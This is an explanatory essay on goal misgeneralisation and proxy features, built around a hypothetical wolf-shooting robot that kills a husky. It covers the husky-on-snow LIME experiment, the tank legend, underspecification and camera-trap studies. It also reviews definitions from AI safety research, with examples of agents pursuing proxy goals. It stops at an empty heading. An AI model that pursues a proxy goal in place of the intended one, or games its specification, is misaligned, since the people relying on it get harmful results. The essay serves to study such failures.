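# Goal misgeneralisation and machines that act on mistaken categories: the case of a robot built to kill wolves

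## What could go wrong with a robot built to kill wolves?

In machine learning, engineers supply examples instead of writing rules, and an automatic procedure adjusts a program until its outputs fit the examples. A program that learns to pick out a category, such as wolves, may come to depend on something that merely accompanied wolves in the examples, and it will still depend on it when circumstances change. The result is only a wrong caption if the program labels photographs, but a machine steered by the program will act on the mistake. AI safety researchers call one form of this problem goal misgeneralisation, in which, roughly, a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

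Suppose a sheep farmer is losing lambs to wolves and buys a robot to patrol the pasture. The robot has wheels, a camera and a rifle. Its makers trained it on several thousand photographs that people had labelled "wolf" or "dog". Through the autumn it works, shooting two wolves and letting the farm's collies pass. In January a neighbour's husky trots down a snowy path towards the flock, and the robot shoots it.

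The wolf-killing robot is a hypothetical example with no known original source, and it is not based on a real incident. The most similar example is probably in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay that Scott Alexander posted on the forum LessWrong in 2011. It describes a machine with a camera and a laser that fires whenever the blue in its picture passes a set level. If someone fits a lens that swaps blue and yellow, the machine shoots yellow things instead. Alexander used the example to ask whether such a machine has a goal at all. If the wolf-killing robot kills a husky, a more practical question is where in the machine the fault lies.

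### From the camera to the shot

The farmer wants to kill wolves that threaten the flock, and these wolves are the intended category. The robot runs a chain of programs, none of which contains the farmer's intention. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes a similar working chain, Trap Tracker RT, software that receives pictures from wildlife cameras and sends out alerts.

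The robot starts with a grid of numbers, the red, green and blue values of every pixel in its camera's picture. A feature is any property that a program can compute from those numbers and use, such as the length of a muzzle, the set of the ears or the brightness of the ground. According to Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, specialists mostly chose the features when they built programs to identify animals in such pictures until about 2016. The field then turned to deep learning, in which a many-layered network finds its own features without anyone having to approve them.

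Next, a detector searches the picture for animals and draws a box around each one. In the African wildlife model that Fergus tested, the software then cuts out a square around the box, with a margin of a fifth of the box's longer side, and passes the cut-out on. If the animal is a husky on a snowy path, the margin is mostly snow.

The cut-out goes to the classifier, the program that assigns it to a category. The makers trained the classifier on photographs that people had labelled with category names. The training distribution is the range of situations in those photographs and how often each occurs. Deployment is the robot's use on the farm, and a distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those in deployment. If all the dogs in the training photographs stood on grass, encountering a dog on snow is a distribution shift. The shift does no harm by itself, since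 a classifier that relies on the muzzle will still work in any weather.

The classifier gives each category a number, say 0.94 for wolf and 0.06 for dog, and the higher number is its confidence score. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026), who released a detector for British mammals, point out in *Democratising Camera Trap AI* that this score measures how certain the model is, not whether it is right, so a detector can be wrong even when its score is high. Before reading 0.94 as a 94% chance of a wolf, someone would have to check the classifier's calibration, which is how closely its confidence scores match how often it is right.

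The robot would fire when the score reaches a set threshold. Trap Tracker RT sends an alert at 0.50 by default. For their British detector, Fergus and colleagues found the best balance of errors at 0.62, and they suggest 0.75 to 0.85 for users who cannot tolerate false positives, which for the robot would be dogs mistaken for wolves. A higher threshold would also produce more false negatives, which are wolves the robot lets through. None of these thresholds would have saved this husky, which scored 0.94.

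The last step is the action, which at most sites that use Trap Tracker RT is an email to a person. At one site in Kenya, where a project has run three cameras since September 2026 to reduce conflict between people and elephants, an elephant alert also opens a valve on the water supply to a well. The farmer's robot would work the same way, with a rifle in place of the valve.

A robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. Engineers might have written the firing policy by hand, as a rule such as "if the wolf score exceeds 0.85, stop, aim and fire". They might instead have trained it by trial and error in a simulator, using a reward, a number that rises when the robot shoots a wolf and drops sharply when it shoots anything else. The specification is the designers' formal statement of what they want, which can be a written rule, a set of labels or a reward function.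 Training uses only the specification, so what the farmer meant affects the robot only to the extent that its makers managed to write it down.

### Four faults behind one dead dog

Any of these could have killed the husky:

- The instruction drew the category wrongly: the farmer's order was to shoot every large canine without a collar, and the husky had slipped its collar.
- The labels were wrong: whoever sorted the training photographs had put a few hundred huskies in the folder marked "wolf".
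- The classifier learned a proxy feature, one that goes along with the intended category in training but does not define it: nearly every wolf in the photographs stood on snow, and the classifier came to respond to snow.
- The system recognised a dog and fired anyway: the classifier returned "dog, 0.97", but in the simulator every animal that approached the sheep had been a wolf, and the firing policy had learned to shoot whatever approached the sheep.

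A badly drawn category can cause harm even when every component works. In Britain, the law protects the native red squirrel and lists the grey as an invasive species, but the European classifier DeepFaune labels both "squirrel", as Fergus (2026) notes in *Standing on Open Shoulders*. A trap that killed any animal with that label would kill the protected species along with the pest. The same paper mentions devices that already depend on finer distinctions, such as predator traps in New Zealand that arm only when their software identifies a target species with enough confidence.

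Wrong labels are hard to avoid when animals look alike. In *Error rates in wildlife image classification*, Gooliaff and Hodges (2019) defend their earlier study, which found that experts were inconsistent in classifying camera pictures of bobcats and Canada lynx. Wolves and huskies are also easy to confuse, and a classifier trained on wrong labels will reproduce the errors, sometimes with high accuracy.

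Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) created a similar snow fault in the laboratory. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, they describe deliberately training a small classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow.

The strangest-sounding of the four failures, firing at a recognised dog, has a close parallel in simulation. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent, a program that acts in an environment, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert that took the right route. When the researchers swapped in a leader that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe the negative reward it was collecting. The reward had been correct throughout, so this was not specification gaming, where a system scores well on a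 faulty specification in a way its designers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes more generally that training a system on an objective does not guarantee that it will pursue that objective rather than a proxy for it.

Some mishaps are capability failures, in which the system no longer does anything competent. An early version of Trap Tracker RT opened a picture one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal in the fragment and sent no alert. A robot with a comparable defect might sit idle or drive into a ditch when the snow came. The robot that shot the husky failed in a different way, because it competently found, tracked and hit its target.

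The four faults look the same to someone watching the robot, so the makers need other evidence to tell them apart. They can check the robot's log to see whether the classifier returned "wolf" or "dog", and look through the training folders for huskies filed as wolves. They can also test the classifier on photographs of similar dogs on grass and on snow to see whether the background changes its answer. The farmer can reread his order to see whether it was badly worded. Finding the right fault matters because each needs a different repair. Correcting the labels won't fix a badly worded order, for example, and neither will improving the classifier fix a policy that ignores it. A robot could easily have two of these faults at once.

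### Why a high test score does not settle it

The makers will have tested the classifier before they sold it. The usual method is to hold back some of the labelled photographs, train on the rest and count how often the classifier labels the held-back ones correctly. This is good at catching a program that has memorised its examples, but it misses all four of the faults above. The test only compares the classifier's answers with the labels, so it doesn't examine the farmer's order. The people who mislabelled the training photographs also labelled the held-back ones, so a classifier that repeats their error is marked correct. If the wolves in the training photographs stood on snow, so did those in the held-back ones, and a classifier that relies on the snow still scores well. The test also doesn't include the rifle, so it doesn't examine the firing policy.

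Suppose the makers hold back 200 photographs for testing: 100 wolves, 97 of them on snow, and 100 dogs, 3 of them on snow. A classifier that relies only on snow gets 97 wolves and 97 dogs right, a score of 97%. A classifier that relies on anatomy but misjudges six blurred pictures also scores 97%. In January, when every dog on the farm stands on snow, the first classifier mistakes every dog for a wolf, while the second still makes only occasional errors. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study of how networks learn such shortcuts, notes that a model that relies on them can be accurate on average but do no better than random guessing where the accompanying pattern is absent or reversed.

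The held-back score estimates a classifier's average error over the training distribution, and many different classifiers can have the same low average. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They looked for it in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, training models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. The models had similar scores on held-back data but performed differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. Two robots from the same production line with the same test score might therefore treat the husky differently.

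A held-back score can even favour the worse system. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two programs that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One learned from the raw posts, including headers and the names of frequent posters. The other learned from the same posts after the researchers had removed many of the features that would not carry over to new material. On held-back posts, the first program scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. On web pages collected separately, 819 for each subject, the first scored 57.3%, not far above chance, and the second scored 69.0%.

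Software that identifies animals in wildlife camera pictures shows a similar gap. Schneider and colleagues trained six networks on 47,279 pictures from 36 locations in Canada. The best network was right 95.6% of the time at locations used in training and 68.7% of the time at new ones. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* reports a model that was 96.8% accurate for 58 species in the United States, but between 36% and 91% accurate on collections from outside its training data. That spread is harder for a buyer to plan for than a steady drop would be, because the buyer can't tell from the 96.8% figure where in the range a new farm will fall.

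Accuracy need not fall steeply at new sites. The African model in Fergus's study named the right species in 90.1% of pictures from sites in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that were not in its training data. Two simpler detectors trained on the same regional data scored 55.6% and 54.7%, mostly because they missed the animal. Establishing this required pictures from new places, but even such a test checks only the part of the robot that identifies animals, so a robot programmed to shoot every dog without a collar could still get a perfect score.

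## Why would a system trained on wolves learn to look for snow?

Training adjusts a classifier until it separates the wolf photographs from the dog photographs, and nothing in that procedure favours the animals' anatomy over the background. If the wolves stand on snow and the dogs do not, the classifier can separate them by the snow alone, which is far easier to detect than the shape of a muzzle. The best-known demonstration is the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, though people who retell it often get its main fact wrong.

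### The husky experiment

The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people could spot it. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran each photograph through part of Inception, a large image-recognition network that Google had already trained on other pictures, and used the outputs of an early layer as features. They then trained a logistic regression on these features, a simple method that gives each feature a fixed weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability.

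When tested on 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled a picture "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" if it did not. The animal's colour, position and pose made no difference.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky on snow, which it called a wolf. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed the same ten photographs with explanations that marked the parts of each picture that had led to the answer, and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators read the replies and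 decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

In the "before" column, 10 of the 27 trusted a classifier that ignored the animal altogether, even though they had studied machine learning and had just seen both of its mistakes. The 12 who mentioned snow all suggested other patterns too, so they suspected snow but had not settled on it as the cause.

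The improvement was large, but the group was small. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so part of the improvement may have come from looking twice. The classifier's flaw was also easy to reveal with explanations, because it relied on one large, visible feature.

Ribeiro's team built their snow detector on purpose, writing in their paper, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". In the popular version, researchers were trying to build a wolf detector and were embarrassed to find that they had built a snow detector. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the writer Gwern, quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk that tells it roughly this way. The experiment shows that a classifier will learn snow if someone arranges the photographs to make it do so, and that trained people can miss the fault. It doesn't show how often the same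 thing happens by accident.

### How LIME finds the snow

The explanations came from LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, a method that the same paper introduced. LIME needs no access to the classifier's inner workings. It covers up parts of a picture and records how the score changes, in five steps:

1. A program divides the picture into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels, called superpixels.
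2. LIME makes many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. The classifier scores every copy.
4. LIME fits a simple formula to those scores. Each patch has one weight, and the formula predicts a copy's score by adding up the weights of the patches still visible. To keep the result readable, LIME gives weights only to a small, fixed number of patches.
5. LIME highlights the patches with the largest positive weights.

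The fourth step uses a weighted least-squares fit. For each copy, LIME takes the difference between the classifier's score and the formula's prediction, squares it, and multiplies it by a number that is larger for copies closer to the original. That number is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the number shrinks with distance. LIME then looks for the formula's weights that minimise the sum of these results over all the copies.

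Suppose the picture of the farm's husky has four patches: head, body, trees and snow. The whole picture scores 0.94 for wolf. With the head greyed out it scores 0.93, and with the snow greyed out it scores 0.08. Across all the copies with patches greyed out, the score is high only when the snow is visible, so the snow gets a weight of roughly 0.86 and the other patches get almost none. The highlighted picture therefore shows only the strip of snow.

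An explanation based on patches of a picture holds only for that picture and its near copies. It can also miss features that aren't confined to particular patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no particular patch accounts for the label.

*Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (van Busschbach, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, repeated the experiment with 20 training photographs and 10 test photographs, all shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. The classifier, a logistic regression that worked directly on the colour values, got seven of the ten test photographs right. LIME, using 5,000 copies of each picture with parts greyed out, again highlighted mainly snow, both for a wolf and for a husky on snow.

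For a husky without snow, however, LIME highlighted nothing. Greying out parts of a snowless picture never adds snow, so the classifier answered "husky" for every copy and all the weights were zero. The highlighted patches also moved when the random seed, the number of copies or the colour of the covered patches changed. Van Busschbach concluded that LIME can expose a crude bias but is too unstable to find subtle ones or to support decisions with serious consequences. This was a small project with a homemade classifier, but the robot's makers could get the same blank result. If they checked only dogs on grass that the robot had labelled correctly, LIME might not show them that it relies on snow.

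### The tank legend

An older story has the same moral. In a common version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly labelled every photograph held back from training but did no better than chance in the army's own tests, because the photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

Gwern's essay collects many conflicting versions of the story. In some, the network had to find tanks among trees, while in others it had to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. Depending on the version, it instead learned to detect the weather, the angle of the shadows or, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told it in 2011, a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The tanks were photographed in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others.

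Gwern and several others searched for years without finding a primary source for the tank story. *Detecting Tanks*, a post about the same search, quotes a 1992 paper that already called the story a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces it to a probable origin in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised the possibility of such a failure at a conference where someone had presented early work on detecting tanks. According to the essay, the researchers had assembled their photographs in a way that avoided the problem. If that is right, decades of retelling turned a sensible question from the audience into a story about a failure that never happened.

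The essay accepts that biased datasets are a real problem but argues that the tank story exaggerates it, and recommends using documented cases instead. That seems fair, because the legend clearly illustrates a possible fault but isn't evidence of how often it occurs.

### Two rules that fit the same photographs

The 20 training photographs of huskies and wolves fit more than one rule. "An animal on snow is a wolf" labels all 20 correctly, and so does any accurate rule about skulls, legs and tails. The two rules produce different labels only when a husky is on snow or a wolf is not.

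A rule that detects wolves and a rule that detects snow can both label every training photograph correctly. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Further training on the same photographs cannot correct a system that has learned the snow rule, because that rule makes no errors on them.

The choice then depends on the learner's bias, its tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others. Many learners, including neural networks, tend to settle on features that are easy to compute from the raw input, which researchers call simplicity bias. A program can detect snow by adding up the brightness of the pixels in the lower part of the picture. Detecting a muzzle is harder because the program has to find several edges in the right arrangement, and the muzzle may be anywhere in the picture, at any size, facing either way.

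Both versions of the husky experiment used learners that were biased towards snow. In the Utrecht repeat, the classifier gave each pixel a fixed weight, so it could represent "white along the bottom" but not "a long muzzle somewhere in the picture". The original classifier used an early layer of Inception, and early layers of such networks respond mostly to edges, colours and textures. A learner better able to detect anatomy could have found a rule based on it, though nothing in these 20 photographs would have favoured that rule over snow.

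*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves, in a simplified setting, that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps, gives priority to a shortcut over the rule that defines the category. That rule is XOR, which depends on whether two inputs differ, as if an animal were a wolf only when it had exactly one of two marks. Neither mark is useful on its own, so the learner has to combine them. The proof covers one small model and does not establish what a large network will do with photographs of wolves.

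Simplicity bias is also useful. A learner with no preference for simple rules could memorise the 20 photographs one by one, which would give it no basis for classifying a twenty-first. The bias causes trouble when the simplest rule that fits the photographs depends on the scenery.

### When the best possible rule still errs

Even a learner with no bias towards simple features, trained on unlimited photographs, can end up following the snow. Suppose the training photographs show equal numbers of wolves and dogs, and the classifier has two cues. Snow is right 95% of the time: 95% of the wolves stand on it and 95% of the dogs do not. Body shape is right 92% of the time, because some pictures are blurred and some dogs look very much like wolves. The cues are independent within each species, so a wolf on snow is no more likely to look dog-shaped than a wolf on grass. With 10,000 wolves and 10,000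 dogs, the numbers come out like this:

| What the picture shows | Wolves | Dogs | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-shaped animal on snow | 8,740 | 40 | Wolf |
| Dog-shaped animal on snow | 760 | 460 | Wolf |
| Wolf-shaped animal, no snow | 460 | 760 | Dog |
| Dog-shaped animal, no snow | 40 | 8,740 | Dog |

A husky on a snowy path normally belongs in the second row. Snow is 19 times as common in the wolf photographs as in the dog photographs (95 divided by 5), and a dog-shaped body is 11.5 times as common among the dogs as among the wolves (92 divided by 8). The odds of "wolf" are therefore 19 to 11.5, a probability of about 62%, so "wolf" is the better answer for the photographs in the folders.

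In all four rows, the best guess depends only on whether there is snow. Body shape changes how confident the guess should be, but not the guess itself. No rule can therefore beat the 95% accuracy of one that looks only at snow. A classifier that relied on body shape alone would score 92%, so makers who compared the two by test score would reject it. Yet on January's snow it would mistake only 8% of the dogs for wolves, while the snow rule would mistake all of them.

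If the robot fires only when its confidence is above 0.85, it will spare the dog-shaped dogs, which score 0.62. It will still shoot the 8% of dogs that are wolf-shaped, because they score 0.995 on snow.

More photographs from the same source would not help, since they would only make the estimates of 95% for snow and 92% for body shape more precise. Better cameras might help. If they made body shape right 96% of the time, the odds that a dog-shaped animal on snow is a wolf would be 19 to 24, or a 44% chance, and the best guess would switch to "dog". Different photographs would help more. If half the wolves and half the dogs stood on snow, snow would not help tell them apart, and the odds would fall to 1 to 11.5, or about 8%. Several training methods against proxy features are based on this idea.

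The two causes call for different responses. In the husky experiment, the learner could have sorted the photographs correctly by either the animal or the snow, and its bias led it to use the snow, so a different learner might have done better. In the two-cue example, snow is the better predictor of the labels in the photographs, so a better learner would rely on it more consistently.

### How the farm can differ from the photographs

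Snow under a husky is a distribution shift in appearance, one of several kinds of shift. The animals belong to the same categories as before, but they or their surroundings look different. In *ShadowWolf*, Dede and Förster (2025) describe work on a detector meant to find wolves near livestock fences and automatically set off a deterrent. They list many such differences, including summer and winter coats, fog, darkness, and the change from a sunny summer forest to a dusty autumn mountainside. They consider it impossible to collect training pictures for every case, partly because wild wolves cannot be posed for photographs.

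The base rate, meaning the share of encounters that involve a wolf, can change even if the animals look exactly as they did in training. It was one half in the two-cue example, but on a farm it might be 1 in 100, with 99 dogs for every wolf. If nothing else changed, the odds that a dog-shaped animal on snow is a wolf would fall from 19:11.5 to 19:1,138.5. The probability of a wolf would then be about 1.6%, but the classifier would still output 62% because it was trained on equal numbers of wolves and dogs.

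Mulero-Pázmány, Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing significant challenges for animal detection in camera trap images*, tested a single network on more than 120,000 pictures of Spanish wildlife, including 232 of fallow deer and 7,197 of red deer, which look similar. The network recognised 92% of the fallow deer, but only 24% of the pictures it labelled "fallow deer" showed one. This is probably because there were so many red deer that even a small share of them, mislabelled, outnumbered all the real fallow deer. Wolves are similarly outnumbered by farm dogs, so a robot could recognise most wolves and still be wrong most of the times it labels an animal a wolf.

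The meaning of a label can also shift, so that the same picture needs a different answer. The Spanish team label feral dogs *Canis lupus familiaris*, which treats the dog as a subspecies of the grey wolf, *Canis lupus*. If the robot's makers sorted such a collection by the first two words of the Latin name, every dog would be labelled a wolf. Broad labels carry a similar risk. *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images* (Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection from Nepal with a "small cat" category that covered both domestic cats and wild jungle cats, and leaves such mixed groups out of its final analysis. A robot trained on an equivalent "large canine" category could learn it perfectly and still be unable to tell wolves from dogs.

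The makers would need a different fix for each shift. If they know the new base rate, they can correct the scores with the arithmetic above. If the meaning of the label has changed, they need new labels. Neither fix helps if the classifier has learned to rely on snow. They would then need to train it on pictures of dogs on snow, or in some other way that makes it use the animal's anatomy.

### Shortcuts nobody planted

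Real classifiers do pick up shortcuts that nobody planned. Ribeiro and colleagues found one in the program that sorted posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism group. The program had learned to use the word, which helps explain why it did so much worse on separately collected web pages.

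AI Futures' blog post *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* warns against citing either the tanks or the huskies as real accidents, and offers two other examples. Networks that had apparently learned to tell a person's gender from the texture of the iris were responding heavily to mascara. A commercial program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on purple marks drawn on the skin, and it did far worse without them. Doctors often draw these marks beside patches they already suspect are cancerous, so the marks do go along with cancer in the clinic, which makes this case close to the robot's.

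The Utrecht thesis found an unplanned shortcut in addition to the planned one, snow. In the wolf picture, LIME highlighted one of the animal's brown legs as well as the snow. Van Busschbach checked the training photographs and noticed that most of the wolves had some part of their brown bodies in that same spot. Someone who removed the snow could still have ended up with a classifier that relied on brown in the middle of the frame.

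The classic study of animals in the wild is *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) by Beery, Van Horn and Perona. They trained networks on pictures from some camera locations in the American Southwest, then tested them on pictures from those locations and from new ones. Errors rose sharply at the new locations. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors but did not close the gap. The paper is also the source of a popular example in the field, in which image-recognition systems identify cows on a green pasture but miss them on a beach.

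A fixed camera makes such shortcuts likely because it photographs the same trees and rocks thousands of times. If deer pass one camera and foxes pass another, a network can identify the species from the trees. But a drop in accuracy at new locations does not prove that the network used the trees. The new camera may hang higher, the animals may be further away, or the mix of species may be different. To isolate the background's effect, researchers have to change the background while keeping the animal the same, which most field studies do not do.

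More recent work suggests that the drop is still common but avoidable in some conditions. *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (Lundeberg, 2025) describes a study of desert bighorn sheep led by Owen Okuley at Oregon State University. Christina Aiello, who worked on the study, calls limited accuracy at new locations one of the biggest problems in using AI for wildlife research. The team trained a model to identify only bighorn sheep, using 10,000 pictures with varied local backgrounds. It was almost 90% accurate, and within the region it did about as well at new sites as at the training sites. This is encouraging for the farmer, who also cares about one species in one region, but a bighorn sheep in the Mojave Desert may not have a lookalike as close as a husky is to a wolf.

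Mulero-Pázmány and colleagues cite the wolf on snow as an example of the danger, so the planted case has become a standard warning for people who build real systems. They used 1.3 million pictures from 91 cameras in two Spanish national parks, plus some from elsewhere. A general network first sorted the animals into four groups, and a specialist network for each group then named the species. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of labels that are right) and recall (the share of animals found), from 92% to 96.2%.

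The researchers took their test pictures in what they call contexts absent from training, but the training and test pictures could still have come from the same cameras. They also argue that their networks learn from the boxed animal rather than the whole scene. A box removes most of the scenery, but a box around a dog standing in snow still includes the snow between its legs. The system identified feral dogs with 95% precision and 99% recall, but the collection contained no wolves, and a network can learn to tell dogs from foxes and lynxes without learning to tell dogs from wolves.

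Bevan and colleagues used pictures from 176 cameras in Kenya and 148 in Nepal. They divided the pictures by date rather than by location, so every part of the survey area appeared in both training and testing. That suits a survey with fixed cameras, but the resulting accuracy applies to places included in the training pictures. They found that the choice of network made no difference to their ecological estimates. Estimates of how many species lived at a site were robust even when 10% of the training labels were wrong or half of the training pictures were missing. Estimates for individual species were less robust, and a less accurate network most affected those for rare species and species with lookalikes, and wolves on farmland are usually both rare and easy to confuse with other animals.

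Dede and Förster tested an actual wolf detector. They trained it on 1,987 images and tested it on 1,140 others from two German wildlife parks, in which people had marked 1,489 wolves by hand. The detector found 846 of the wolves, a recall of 57%. Of the 927 boxes it drew, 81 were wrong. A wolf counted as found only if the area shared by the detector's box and the hand-drawn one was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered, so some of the wolves counted as missed were partly found.

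The detector's recall was lower by day (51%) than by night (73%), probably because people could mark distant wolves in daylight that the detector could not make out. At night the camera's infrared lamp reached only about 15 metres, so the pictures showed no distant wolves. The overall recall of 57% would therefore differ on a farm with a different mix of day and night pictures.

The full system also cuts out whatever moves against the background, and volunteers vote on both these cut-outs and the detector's finds. It found 808 wolves at the same standard for matching boxes, fewer than the detector alone. It found 986 when the boxes had to overlap by only a tenth of their combined area, but the researchers give no figure for the detector alone at that looser standard, so the higher count can't be attributed entirely to the votes.

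For the farmer's husky, the choice of test pictures matters more than any of these figures. The cameras hung on the fences of wolf enclosures, so the test gives little idea of how often the detector would mistake a dog for a wolf. The researchers also tagged each picture for weather, and none of the 1,140 was tagged for snow.

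## What is goal misgeneralisation, and where has it been shown?

A proxy can also steer an agent, a system that takes one action after another. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, gives the example of a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in a maze. In every training maze, the cheese was in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner. It could navigate mazes it had never seen, but it used that skill to reach the wrong place.

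### Where the idea came from

Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the problem back to at least 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early writers on AI safety, wrote about it outside academic journals. That discussion already compared the problem to evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet most people care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. Selection produced these desires because food and love went along with having descendants.

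Hubinger and colleagues examined the concern in a 2019 academic paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They focused on mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a program that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the designers'. Langosco and colleagues say that this paper and an essay by Mikulik from the same year were perhaps the first to explicitly distinguish failures of goals from failures of capability.

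Hubinger used the name "objective robustness failure" in 2020, and Langosco's team used it in an earlier version of their paper. Rohin Shah of DeepMind then proposed "goal misgeneralisation", which the team adopted partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards. The newer name also covers more than mesa-optimisation. The mouse may have learned only a habit of heading up and right, and the researchers do not claim that their agents search for plans internally.

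### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define a policy as showing goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average, behaves there more like an agent with a goal than like an unoptimised device. A device here is any fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it, such as "turn left at a wall". They took the comparison between agents and devices from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018).

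To make the comparison exact, let τ (tau) be a trajectory, the record of everything the system met and did in one run. The definition uses two weighted averages, called mixtures:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first sum covers a list of possible goals, each written as a reward function R. For each goal, p_agt(τ | R) is the probability of this run if the system were pursuing R, and η_agt(R) is the weight the researchers gave that goal before watching the run. The total, p_agt(τ), is the probability of the run if the system has an unknown goal from the list. The second sum, p_dev(τ), does the same for a list of devices, d. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ).

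Suppose a system makes ten moves on a grid of 400 squares, all towards one corner. Each square is a possible goal with a weight of 1/400. If a system heading for that corner would make each of these moves with probability 0.9, the corner alone contributes 0.9¹⁰/400, or about 0.00087, to the first sum. Suppose the only device on the other list picks one of four directions at random. It would produce the same ten moves with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about 0.00000095. The agent explanation therefore scores about 900 times higher, even though its weight is spread over 400 goals.

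The same calculation also gives the probability that the system has each goal. After the run, this probability is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R). If a mouse keeps running to the empty corner, its goal is much more likely to be the corner than the cheese.

Langosco and colleagues tried the formula on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with four kinds of path that they had scripted themselves:

| Path | Probability that it came from an agent |
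|---|---|
| To the goal, in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place, after the goal had moved | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless it met a memorised route | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it was | 0.9999 |

The formula separated the second row, which is goal misgeneralisation, from the third, which is a capability failure. But the researchers had scripted each path to be a clear case, and a trained network may behave in ways that fall somewhere in between. They also concede that the sums soon become impossible to compute for large environments and that a sensible starting weight for each goal is hard to choose. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau's team had also tried the method only in small gridworlds. In their larger experiments, Langosco's team watched what the agent did and named a plausible goal that would account for it.

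*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to such measures more generally. It argues that any verdict drawn from behaviour depends on the researchers' assumptions about goals and agents, including the assumption that someone can list the possible goals. On a grid, the possible goals are the squares. For the farmer's robot, the list would have to include shooting wolves, shooting whatever approaches the sheep, shooting whatever stands on snow, and many goals that nobody has thought of.

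### A system that could have done the right thing

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, base their definition on two ideas. A system is capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one.

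The second definition mainly adds the requirement that the system could have pursued the intended goal. Suppose the images of the new mazes were too coarse to show the cheese, and the mouse went to the corner. The mouse would earn low reward and still look like an agent with a goal, so its behaviour would meet the first definition. It would not meet the second, because no quick tuning would let the mouse find cheese it cannot see.

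The second definition also applies to any learning system, while the first needs a reward and a sequence of actions. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights for a customer, Alice, by finding numerical weights for price, stops and night travel that explain her past choices. Alice dislikes all three, with true weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns from two of her choices, and in both she took the only non-stop flight, which happened to leave at night. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices just as well, and an assistant that settles on them will look for expensive night flights. It is still capable of serving Alice, because changing the weights is all it would take to make it do so.

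Neither definition is complete. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and what counts as "quickly" remains open. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco's team never formally defined "low" reward and that Shah's team gave no formal reference value. They propose measuring performance against what would have happened with no agent. By that standard, a mouse that misses the cheese leaves matters as they were, but a robot that shoots the neighbour's dog leaves them worse than if the farmer had never switched it on.

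### A yellow gem or a red line

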